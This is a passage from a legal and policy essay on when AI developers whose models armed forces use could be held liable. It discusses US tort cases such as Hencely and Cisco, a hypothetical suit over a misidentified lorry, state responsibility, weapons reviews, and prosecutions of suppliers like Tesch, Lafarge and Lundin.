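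Vetting transfers more easily to AI models because a buyer can test a model before using it, much as a company checks guards before arming them. But a flaw in a model can affect every headquarters that uses it on the same day, whereas a badly chosen guard endangers the people nearby. The military therefore has a stronger reason to test a model than to check any one guard, and to repeat the tests for each new version.

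Governments also have a different kind of leverage over AI developers than over private military contractors. The State Department could have hurt Blackwater badly by ending its contract, whereas Anthropic stood to lose far more from the effect of the government's measures on its other business than from losing its Pentagon contract. A government can therefore put great pressure on an AI developer, although in Anthropic's case it did so to remove limits on military use, not to enforce them.

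### Attempts to extend the codes to AI

ICoCA now argues that its Code already applies to some technology companies. Its paper *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025) notes that the Code covers any company that provides security services, "irrespective of how such company describes itself". The paper counts intelligence, surveillance and cybersecurity as security services, and names Palantir and SpaceX as examples of technology companies in the security business. The Code applies much more clearly to Palantir, which is an integrator, than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

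Meeting the definition has little practical effect on a company that has not joined ICoCA. Galvin (2025), writing for the association, observes that AI start-ups and data firms offer services within the Code's scope but "operate outside traditional oversight mechanisms". ICoCA has proposed ways for them to join and procedures for monitoring them. It would need new skills to monitor them, since inspecting a model is very different from visiting a guard post.

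According to ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance* (2025), the Code also has no explicit reference to app developers or cloud providers, and its focus on how companies use a product leaves out most of the product's development. Leaving out development is a serious omission for a frontier developer, which does most of its work before any army receives the model. The paper summarises discussions among twenty experts who met in Geneva in March 2025. They considered a full revision of the Code as well as lighter changes, such as adding technology terms to existing articles or updating the indicators that ICoCA uses to check compliance. ICoCA's strategy for 2024 to 2030 includes writing standards on new technology into the Code.

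Practical guidance has moved faster than the rules. In November 2024 ICoCA and the Geneva think tank ICT4Peace published a toolkit for security companies, with advice on topics such as biased algorithms, data storage and complaints. ICT4Peace planned to turn it into an online AI platform in 2026, and the Canton of Geneva has since advertised a live demonstration for security and cybersecurity firms. Security companies need this guidance. Every ICoCA member and affiliate advertised at least one digital service in 2024, up from 68.5 percent two years earlier, but the association found that most security companies lacked the knowledge to use advanced technology responsibly. The toolkit is only advice, however, and is written mainly for companies that use such technology rather than those that train the models.

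The Code's most useful provision for an AI developer is Article 25, which requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights law or IHL. A developer could meet part of this duty by testing its model for military uses, warning the buyer about known failures and refusing plainly unlawful requests. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, however, training a model to refuse could expose an American developer to a supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon could remove that risk by writing Article 25 into its AI contracts. This would be consistent with an "any lawful use" clause, since a use that violates IHL is not lawful.

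## When victims can sue an AI supplier in US courts

ICoCA cannot order a company to pay damages, so a victim who wants compensation from an American AI supplier will usually need to sue in an American court. Most claims would rest on tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and comes mainly from the individual states. A military supplier can argue in its defense that federal law overrides state law. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that defense in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Two months later, it closed off a different kind of claim in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

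### The contractor defence

The defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia during a training exercise, and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward, so the manufacturer could not have followed both the contract and the rule the father wanted.

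Congress has kept the government immune from suits over discretionary choices, such as which helicopter design to buy. The Court did not want victims to challenge those choices by suing the company that carried them out. It held that state law gives way if three conditions are met. The government must have approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment must have matched them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

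This defence generally does not cover a stock model, or a defect that the specifications did not address. In the Court's example, the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. The manufacturer can then add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so a victim can sue over its absence.

A general-purpose AI model is more like the air conditioner than the helicopter hatch. A contract can set an accuracy score or a security standard, but nobody specifies how the model should interpret a blurred picture of a lorry. That behaviour results from training, and even the developer learns about it by testing. Selling the same model to banks also makes it look like a stock model. Anthropic's government version, Claude Gov, was more specialised, but that would help Anthropic only if the government had chosen the feature that caused the harm.

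The *Boyle* defence probably does not apply just because the Pentagon approved a model, though a developer could argue that the Pentagon tests each version before installing it and that the approved file, with billions of exact numbers, is more precise than any blueprint. *Boyle* protects an approved design because its dangers "may well reflect a significant policy judgment by Government officials", and an official who approves a file of numbers has not made a judgement about how the model should treat lorries in bad light. The defence fits much better if the military asked for something specific, such as software that flags possible rocket launchers at a lower level of confidence.

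### A suicide bombing at Bagram

Some federal courts gave companies in war zones a broader protection, known as battlefield preemption, until *Hencely* ended it in April 2026. The Fourth Circuit had barred any tort claim that arose from a contractor's part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

On Veterans Day 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old American soldier, tried to question Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who was walking towards a race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people, wounding 17 and leaving Hencely permanently disabled. Nayeb worked at the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. The Army knew about his Taliban past but had cleared him under a policy of hiring Afghans wherever possible.

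Fluor had to keep workers like Nayeb in "constant view" whenever they left their work sites. Army investigators found that the company relied on a sign-out system instead, and that nobody noticed him missing for nearly an hour. Lax supervision had also let him check out tools he used to build the bomb, even though he did not need them for his job.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, held that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Thomas wrote that even if the military's interest in running a war can override state law, it does so only when the conduct at issue "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". The case went back to the lower courts, where Hencely can continue the suit. The ruling did not award damages.

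Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution bars such suits because it gives the federal government control of war. In 1804 the Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders. In 2008 the Defense Department warned contractors not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from claims over their own actions.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that state tort law has no part in war because states have none. He also raised a practical objection. Fluor planned to blame the military, which Hencely could not sue, and so might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about why they let a former Taliban member onto the base. This objection would be stronger in a case about targeting, because choosing what to bomb is much closer to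 the core of war than escorting a worker to the gate.

The ruling should help foreign civilians as well as soldiers. Thomas relied heavily on Judge Merrick Garland's dissent in a 2009 case that Iraqis brought over abuse at Abu Ghraib. In that case, the D.C. Circuit adopted its own version of battlefield preemption. That version no longer stands after *Hencely*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). According to the same paper, Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons tests, or narrow it further.

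### Cisco and the end of most international law claims

In *Cisco*, followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China, alleged that the American company had built surveillance technology that China used to identify and catch them, and that Chinese officials then tortured them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, which was also the basis for the verdict against CACI. One of them also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows some victims of torture to claim damages from the individuals who inflicted it.

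Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the Alien Tort Statute lets courts hear certain cases but gives them no power to create new rights to sue. She reasoned that this power belongs to Congress, especially where a judgment could affect foreign policy. Because victims cannot sue the main wrongdoer under the statute, they cannot sue a company that helped either. The 1991 Act does create a right to sue, but only against a person who "subjects" someone to torture, and Barrett held that this excludes people who merely assist. Two of the three justices who dissented on the Alien Tort Statute agreed with her about the 1991 Act, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort Statute* (2026).

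*Hencely* makes it easier for victims to sue a military contractor for carelessness, while *Cisco* makes it much harder for them to sue a company for knowingly helping a government to commit atrocities. The Court's reasoning is more consistent than the results, since it refused to invent either an immunity that Congress had not enacted (*Hencely*) or a right to sue (*Cisco*). Thomas, Barrett and Justice Neil Gorsuch were in both majorities.

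Oddly, a developer whose model mistakes a farmer for a fighter may now be easier to sue than one whose model correctly identifies dissidents for a government that tortures them. The accurate model has no obvious defect, so the complaint against its developer is that selling it helped the government torture people, and *Cisco* restricted that kind of claim.

The underlying prohibitions have not changed. In March, Michael De Dora of the digital-rights group Access Now argued in a statement published by the Center for Constitutional Rights that AI "cannot be used to obscure responsibility for unlawful violence". But victims need a law that lets them sue, and Batt (2026), in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, expects them to turn to state tort law, foreign courts, or foreign law applied by American courts. The last option has worked at least once,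 in 2024, when a Florida jury found the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives.

The Antiterrorism Act still allows claims for aiding and abetting, and Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026) warns companies to expect more such claims. The Act covers Americans harmed by international terrorism, so it would not help foreign families whose relatives died in a US air strike.

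### The suits already in court

No lawsuit against an AI supplier over a particular strike appears to be public. Relatives of people killed in other American strikes have sued the government instead. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names only the United States as defendant in a case about two Trinidadian men who died when a US missile hit their boat in October 2025.

The closest cases against technology suppliers concern attacks in Ukraine. In December 2025, dozens of victims and relatives filed five suits in Texas against the chip makers Texas Instruments, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They said investigators had found the companies' parts in the remains of Russian weapons, according to The Texas Lawbook. One of the attacks was the 8 July 2024 strike on Kyiv, The Kyiv Independent reported. The plaintiffs argued that the companies knew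 or should have known that middlemen were passing chips to Russia.

At a hearing in May, the lawyer for Texas Instruments replied that the plaintiffs had to connect his client's chips to the specific missiles and show that the chips got there through misconduct. Curriden (2026) reports in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* that Intel's lawyer also argued that federal export law left no room for state claims. On 1 July, Judge Sidney Fitzwater rejected the federal-law argument but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was "a substantial factor in bringing about the injuries", Curriden reported.

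On 11 August another group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes long-range radio antennas. They seek more than $75 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*. DiCello Levitt's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Russian drone units use the antennas to coordinate attacks on civilians, and that Ubiquiti supplied them through distributors despite an export ban. The allegations are untested, and TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families over claims its tech powered Russian battlefield drones* reported a week later that the company had not responded and that no American or European authority had charged it.

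The Ubiquiti complaint seems designed for the law after *Cisco*. It relies on New York tort law, including claims that the company aided and abetted assault and battery, so it does not need the Alien Tort Statute. The plaintiffs also argue that the lack of a kill switch was a design defect. They say the antennas contacted Ubiquiti's servers for software updates, so the company could have used an update to disable those in Russian hands. They cite SpaceX's whitelist of Starlink terminals as proof that this was possible.

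An AI developer usually knows which army it is supplying, so victims would not have to trace its product through smugglers, as they would with chips. But they would have more trouble proving that the product was used in an attack, because a model is much harder to identify from wreckage than a chip.

### A lawsuit in California, step by step

Suppose US forces at war abroad use a California developer's model to read drone images. The model labels a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. An officer looks at the label and the picture for a minute and approves a strike, which kills six farm workers. Their relatives cannot sue the US government for negligence, because the law that allows such suits excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, so they sue the developer.

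Getting into court is fairly easy. Federal courts can hear disputes between foreigners and American citizens or companies, and a company can face any kind of claim in the state where it has its headquarters. The Ubiquiti plaintiffs rely on both rules. The relatives could also sue in state court, although The Texas Lawbook reports that the defendants in the chip cases had those suits moved to federal court within hours.

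The judge would then have to decide which country's law applies. A federal court uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. South Carolina normally applies the law of the place of injury, while California compares the interests of the places involved, which could still lead to foreign law. Alito illustrated the difficulty of applying foreign law with Afghanistan, whose civil code has more than 2,400 articles but covers causation in one sentence. Thomas answered that American courts have long applied foreign law. The relatives would probably prefer California law because lawyers can predict it better. They would also need to file quickly. The chip makers argued that the Ukrainians had missed a two-year deadline, and the Ukrainians replied that war suspends the deadline.

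Under California law, the relatives would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. A developer that sells an image-reading model to an army can easily foresee that a mistake might kill somebody. But it would argue that its duty is to its customer and that the army is responsible for the people it attacks. If the court accepted a duty, the relatives would have to show what a careful developer would have done. Fitzwater asked the Ukrainians' lawyer how anyone could know what ordinary care was, and the lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense". For AI, experts could compare the developer's tests with those of its rivals, but there is no settled standard for a model that helps choose targets.

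The relatives might also claim negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. The claim fits a company that supplied Russia's army in breach of an export ban. To win against the developer, the relatives would have to persuade a California jury that the US military was unfit to have the model, and few judges would let the case reach a jury.

A claim that the product was defective avoids this problem. Courts disagree on whether software is a product, but the relatives could bring a similar claim for negligent design. One wrong label would not be enough, since every image-reading system makes mistakes. They would need to show that a safer design was practical, for example one that reported low confidence when a picture was too blurred to tell a pipe from a rocket tube. The argument that the developer should have included a kill switch would be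 weak if the model ran on a sealed network that the developer could not reach.

Causation is harder to prove, because the relatives must first show that the model played any part in the strike. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and wrote to his family. But according to the monitoring group Airwars, the military now says it cannot tell whether that strike used AI. If the military has no record, a family can lose its case against the supplier even though the military has admitted the killing.

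With good records, the officer's approval would not automatically protect the developer. Courts generally hold a company responsible for someone else's later mistake if that mistake was foreseeable, and labels are made to be relied on. The relatives would have a strong case if logs showed that officers approved most images labelled as launchers and few of the others. Their case would be weak if the officer also had an intercepted call about a launcher on that road and would have approved the strike anyway. The developer could also blame the integrator if the integrator's screen had displayed the model's "possible launcher" label as a plain red box.

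The developer would next raise the contractor defence, arguing that the relatives are really complaining about the strike, which was the military's decision. The relatives would answer that they are challenging how the company trained and tested its model, and that the Pentagon did not ask for a model that mistakes pipes for rockets. The relatives have the better argument under *Hencely*, but their evidence would be much weaker than Hencely's, since he had an Army report that mainly blamed the contractor.

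Even if the relatives were winning, the government could end the case by invoking the state secrets privilege to keep the drone images and the model's answers out of court. Alito called this a last resort, but noted that the government had not ruled it out in Hencely's case. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California dismissed a suit by five men who alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights on which the CIA took them abroad for torture. The court held that a trial would risk revealing secrets, however careful the judge was.

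The political question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, is as great a threat to the relatives' case. The same appeals court applied it in 2007 to a suit against Caterpillar over bulldozers the Israeli army used to demolish Palestinian homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so ruling against the company would have meant condemning American foreign policy. *Hencely* did not decide how far this doctrine protects contractors. The relatives could argue that a jury can judge the model's training without judging the war, but this would become difficult once the developer blamed the officer. They would probably be more likely to lose on secrecy or on this doctrine than on the contractor defence.

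### What the contract and a warning change

An "any lawful use" clause would protect the developer less than it might hope. The clause sets out what the military may do with the model, not how the model must behave, so it is not a precise specification. A developer that had agreed to every lawful use could also hardly call targeting unforeseeable, whereas one whose contract forbade targeting could argue that the army had misused its product. An unlawful strike would fall outside the clause, but to establish that, the developer would have to accuse its own customer of breaking the law of war.

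The clause could matter more if the military used it to demand a particular change. Suppose the model originally had a check that stopped it from labeling vehicles in very blurred images, and the Pentagon ordered the developer to remove the check because it slowed officers down. If the relatives sued over the missing check, they would be challenging the military's own choice, much as the father did in *Boyle*.

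A documented warning can help either the developer or the victims. It helps the developer by meeting the third condition of the contractor defence and making the officer's reliance on the model look less reasonable. But it also proves that the developer knew about the danger and sold the model anyway, and the farm workers never saw the warning. A warning's usefulness also depends on which uses it covers. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which would be more useful evidence if a weapon had fired without human approval than it would be here, where an officer approved the strike.

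The table applies these points to the misread lorry.

| What the records show | Contractor defence | Effect on the relatives' claim |
|---|---|---|
| An "any lawful use" clause and nothing more | Probably fails | Easier to show that targeting was foreseeable |
| A general warning that the model makes mistakes | Probably fails | Little |
| A specific warning about misread lorries, with no reply from the military | Probably fails, because nobody specified the behaviour | Proves knowledge, but shifts some blame to the officer |
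| A specific warning, then a military order to remove the check | Probably succeeds | Very weak |
| The same order, but the developer hid a test showing the danger | Fails | Strong |

A developer therefore has a good legal reason to test its model for military tasks and put the results in writing. The incentive is imperfect, since a company that never runs the tests has no known dangers to disclose. But failing to test would be evidence of negligence, and without precise specifications the company could not use the contractor defence anyway.

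### Indemnity and insurance

A developer that lost a lawsuit might not have to pay the damages itself if another party had agreed to indemnify it (cover its losses). A 1958 law lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work. It is not publicly known whether any AI developer has this protection. A developer and an integrator can also agree in their contract which of them pays, but a small integrator could cover little of a large verdict.

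A supplier may have to pay for more than its own share of the fault. Alito pointed out that under South Carolina law Fluor could owe Hencely all of his compensatory damages even if the military was partly to blame, since nobody can collect from the military. Under the same rule, an AI developer could have to pay for harm caused partly by an officer's carelessness.

Insurance may not cover an AI supplier against these lawsuits. Lloyd's of London requires its insurers to limit cover for war in their cyber policies, according to Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*. Cyber policies mostly deal with cyber incidents, but many ordinary liability policies also exclude war. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that several insurers did not have to defend the telecoms company Ericsson against claims that it had funded terrorist groups (Law360's *5th Circ. Frees Ericsson Insurers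 In Terrorism Funding Row*).

Liability insurance generally covers accidents but not deliberate wrongs. *Cisco* pushes victims towards claims of negligence rather than complicity, so it may have made insurers slightly more likely to pay, provided the policy has no war exclusion. A developer with military customers would do well to check for that exclusion before it signs a contract.

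## Responsibility of states and companies under international law

A military strike may have broken international law even if an American court dismisses a family's claim against an AI supplier. If it did, the state whose forces carried out the strike would owe reparation. If the strike was a crime, prosecutors could also charge people who knowingly helped with it, and in some countries they could charge the supplier.

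### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in articles it finished in 2001. Courts treat most of the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state always answers for its own armed forces, so the company's conduct needs separate analysis only if the company itself does something that would be unlawful for a state, for example if an employee runs a cyber operation that shuts down a hospital.

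Article 5 makes a state responsible for the conduct of a company that its law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", as long as the company is acting in that role. The Commission gives the example of a security firm that guards prisoners. Selling or training a model does not fit this description. The contractors who searched cars in Gaza in 2025 came closer, but their powers came from a ceasefire agreement rather than one state's law, so it is hard to say which state would be responsible for them under Article 5.

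Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. Instructions are easier to prove than control. If the military tells a company's engineer to remove a model's refusal for a raid, the engineer's change counts as the state's act. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the abuses of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped to choose their targets. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but only for organised armed groups, and the International Court declined to adopt it in 2007. Under either test, a Pentagon contract alone would not make everything Anthropic did an act of the United States.

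A claim against a state usually requires no proof of intent to harm. An army that could feasibly have checked a target and did not has broken its duty to take precautions. Such a claim looks strong in the case of the school in Minab, which appeared on public maps. Finding a court to hear it is difficult, because normally only a state can bring such a claim and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both sides. Iran used to sue the United States there under a 1955 friendship treaty, but the US withdrawal from that treaty took effect in 2019.

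### Lending a model to an ally

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if it committed the act itself. Under the Commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend to facilitate the act. For example, an ally might use a targeting model lent by the United States to bomb a clinic deliberately. The United States could be responsible if it knew of the plan and kept the system running, but not merely because the software was American.

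The Red Cross thinks the Geneva Conventions go further and forbid help whenever the recipient's past conduct gives good reason to expect violations. The United States rejects this reading. The difference matters for AI because a government that lends a model for months of use seldom knows about each target.

A private sale does not count as aid from a state just because the seller has its headquarters there. An export licence, public money or an intelligence-sharing agreement could change that. Nicaragua sued Germany in 2024 over arms exports and other support for Israel. The International Court of Justice declined to order an immediate halt, but it reminded all states of their duties when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict.

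### Whether a model needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

The treaty does not define its terms, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it covers decision-support systems. On a narrow reading, such a system is like a map or a radio, because it injures nobody until a person decides to attack. On a broader reading, it is part of a method of warfare because it affects how an army chooses targets. The ICRC recommends legal reviews for these systems, along with rigorous testing, good data and training on automation bias, but calls its recommendations preliminary.

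The broader reading of the duty to review is better for software whose output normally feeds into attacks. Maven proposes targets, matches weapons to them and transmits the order, which is far more than a map does. A model that orders spare parts needs no review. Since one general-purpose model can do both jobs, lawyers should review the intended use rather than the model itself. The duty falls on the state, but the state would need the developer's test results to review the use properly.

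The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one. Changing the typeface on the screen would not require one, but retraining the model may, even if it improves average performance. Suppose the old version misreads 2 lorries in 100 overall and the new one misreads only 1, but the new one misreads 10 in 100 during dust storms. The overall accuracy score would hide a change that could determine whether officers may rely on the model in a desert.

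A sensible rule would require a legal review whenever an update could change which people or objects the system presents as targets. This is fairly easy for a model delivered as a file, because the Pentagon already tests each new version before installing it and could add a legal review. It is harder for a cloud service that the developer can alter overnight. A contract could solve this by barring the developer from changing the version in use until the military's lawyers have reviewed the update.

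A review would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab, because its reviewers might have assumed the database was accurate. They would have had to examine the whole system and the people using it, including how officers behave when a record is old.

### What a supplier has to know

An employee can be an accomplice to a war crime only if somebody else commits one. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can generally convict a person of attacking civilians only if the person meant to attack them. An officer who honestly mistakes a clinic for an arms depot does not commit this crime, so the engineer who supplied the officer's software cannot be an accomplice to it. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but the ICC's rules are stricter, so the UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab would probably not satisfy them. Neither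 the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court would also need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council.

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, ICC judges read this as requiring more than knowledge. Earlier tribunals convicted people who knew that their help would assist a crime, provided that the help had a substantial effect on the crime. In 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld a 50-year sentence for Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, partly on this basis. Taylor had supplied rebels while knowing about their atrocities, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he wanted them to commit those atrocities.

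The Yugoslavia tribunal narrowed that standard in 2013, when it acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a general whose army had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because he had not "specifically directed" his help towards their crimes. Another panel of the same tribunal rejected this requirement within a year.

Suppose a developer learns that an army is using its model to select villages for unlawful deportation, and keeps sending updates because the contract is profitable. Its managers would face a serious risk of liability under the knowledge standard, but could argue under Article 25(3)(c) that their purpose was to make money. That argument might not protect them, because Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends, and the unit carrying out the deportations could be such a group.

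The ICC can try those managers but not their company, because Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute gives it jurisdiction only over natural persons. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the statute in 1998, but the proposal failed, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own laws.

### The man who sold Zyklon B

The best-known conviction of a supplier, that of Bruno Tesch, came long before the Rome Statute. Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that distributed the cyanide pesticide Zyklon B and taught customers to use it. The SS used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn.

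Prosecutors had to prove that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The trial was mostly about whether they knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described advising officials to kill Jews with gas instead of shooting them. The court never saw the report. Another employee said that Tesch had told her the gas was being used on people. Tesch denied knowing this and argued that the camps needed large quantities for disinfection.

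The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged both men that May. It acquitted Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told its members that even if Drosihn knew, he could not be guilty unless he was in a position to influence the supply.

An AI case would probably lack the most damaging of these facts. Murdering prisoners is never lawful, whereas an army can use a targeting model lawfully on most days and unlawfully on one. The gas killed people directly, while an officer has to act on a model's answer. Tesch's firm also made a new decision with each shipment, because the camps used up the gas and needed more. A developer that has handed over a finished model makes no such decision until it supplies an update. A hosted service is closer to the repeated shipments, since the developer could stop it at any time.

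Tesch was convicted even though Zyklon B had ordinary civilian uses. Likewise, a model's general usefulness would not protect an executive who knew about a particular criminal use of it. Drosihn's acquittal should reassure most engineers, because they cannot cancel a military contract, but not a chief executive who can.

Modern courts have also convicted suppliers. In 2007, an appeal court in The Hague sentenced a Dutch businessman for complicity in war crimes after his company sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that went into weapons used on Kurdish civilians (Schibbye, 2026, *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*).

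### Lafarge in Syria

France can prosecute companies, and on 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge, four former executives and four other people of financing terrorism in 2013 and 2014. The court's summary, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026), puts the total paid to Islamic State, Jabhat al-Nusra and Ahrar al-Sham at €5,593,897. The money reached them through security payments, middlemen, road tolls and suppliers that the groups controlled. In return, Lafarge's Syrian factory could keep its trucks and workers moving. According to *French court upholds Syria 'crimes against humanity' charge against Lafarge*, the company has acknowledged paying middlemen nearly €13 million but denied responsibility for any money that reached terrorist groups.

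The court found, relying heavily on the defendants' emails, that they knew where Lafarge's money was going. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone at the company supported terrorism. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the judges rejected the claim that armed groups had extorted the company, because Lafarge had gained commercially from the arrangements and could have closed the factory. The defendants also suggested that French intelligence had wanted the company to stay. The court found that no French official had asked it to, and added that such a request would have made no difference. An AI company might therefore be unable to defend a sale by saying its government encouraged it, although selling to a state's army is very different from paying Islamic State.

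Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received a six-year prison sentence. Lafarge received the maximum fine of €1.125 million, plus a €4.57 million customs fine that it shares with four former executives. The company and its eight co-defendants have appealed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *France*, 2026). On 26 May the appeal court released Lafont and his former deputy, Christian Herrault, under supervision, explaining that the convictions were not final (Cour d'appel de Paris, *DEMANDES DE MISE EN LIBERTE DANS LE DOSSIER DE FINANCEMENT DU TERRORISME*, 2026). About 190 former Syrian employees got nothing from the verdict, because French law treats terrorist financing as an offence against the public interest rather than against particular victims.

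A separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity continues, and it matters more for AI suppliers. Investigating judges charged Lafarge with this offence, a lower court dismissed the charge in 2019, and France's Court of Cassation (2021) overturned the dismissal. It held that an accomplice needs only to know that others are committing or about to commit such crimes, and to help them. That the accomplice "acts with a view to pursuing a commercial activity" concerns motive, not intent, according to the ruling as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* (2022). A French court could therefore convict a supplier that might escape conviction under the ICC's "purpose" wording.

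### Lundin in Sudan

In November 2021 Swedish prosecutors charged Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, who had run Lundin Oil, with complicity in grave war crimes in southern Sudan between 1999 and 2003. The company was exploring Block 5A during a civil war. Prosecutors say government forces and an allied militia bombed civilians and burned villages to gain control of the area. The prosecutors accuse the two men of asking the government to make the army responsible for security, knowing that the army would have to seize territory first, but not of ordering attacks.

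The prosecutors apply a lower standard of knowledge than the one in the Lafarge case. In Åklagarmyndigheten's *Prosecution for complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, they argue that the men understood that the army was fighting unlawfully or were at least "indifferent" to it. They also want to confiscate about 1.39 billion kronor from the company, as the present value of its profit from selling the business.

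At the end of the trial, prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. They relied on a demand for the army to secure a 50-kilometre radius around the company's operations. One circle of that radius covers about 7,900 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of Block 5A. To prove knowledge, they cited an internal security report that linked the army's arrival to the discovery of oil, and warnings from journalists and international organisations. They also argued that staff showed little interest in finding out what happened to civilians.

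Both men deny the charges. According to Schibbye's *Lundin’s defence makes their case* (2026), Lundin's lawyers replied that nobody had shown that the 50-kilometre demand ever reached the government. They said that receiving reports was different from making decisions, and that prosecutors had not traced any request from the company through the government to the soldiers who committed particular crimes. That objection would help an AI developer even more, because its model might be one of many tools in a headquarters.

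Stockholm's district court has postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the court is still writing it (Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026)). If the court convicts on the basis of indifference, companies in Sweden will have less reason to avoid asking how an army uses their products. An acquittal could rest on the evidence about Sudan and leave the indifference standard unchanged.

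### Due diligence and the UN report on Gaza

Companies also have responsibilities under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not binding. Under them, every company should look for harm connected with its business, act on what it finds and report on the results. A company that contributes to abuse should stop doing so and help repair the damage. If its product is only linked to abuse through a customer, it should use whatever influence it has over the customer to try to stop the abuse, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

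The UN's experts expect companies to carry out heightened due diligence in a war, which means studying the conflict as well as their own operations. A developer would ask which unit wants the model, for what task, and how that unit has treated civilians. It would also ask the army to report incidents, and would plan how to withdraw without suddenly cutting off a hospital that uses the same service. The ICRC encourages technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations. A developer that cannot see military use on a sealed network would have to rely on information from the customer, press reports and its own tests.

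Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, applied these principles to dozens of companies in a report to the Human Rights Council in mid-2025. She accused them of profiting from Israel's occupation and from what she called genocide in Gaza. She wrote that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave Israel's government broad access to cloud and AI services, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe Palantir had supplied its AI platform to the military. She urged the ICC and national courts to investigate companies and their executives, although the ICC has jurisdiction only over the executives.

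Israel called the report legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese that July, citing among other things her letters to American companies. Alphabet had already said its cloud contract with Israel was not aimed at military or intelligence work. Palantir has denied any connection with Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli target-generation systems, but has said it is proud to support Israel's defence in other ways. In September, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit after press reports about mass surveillance.

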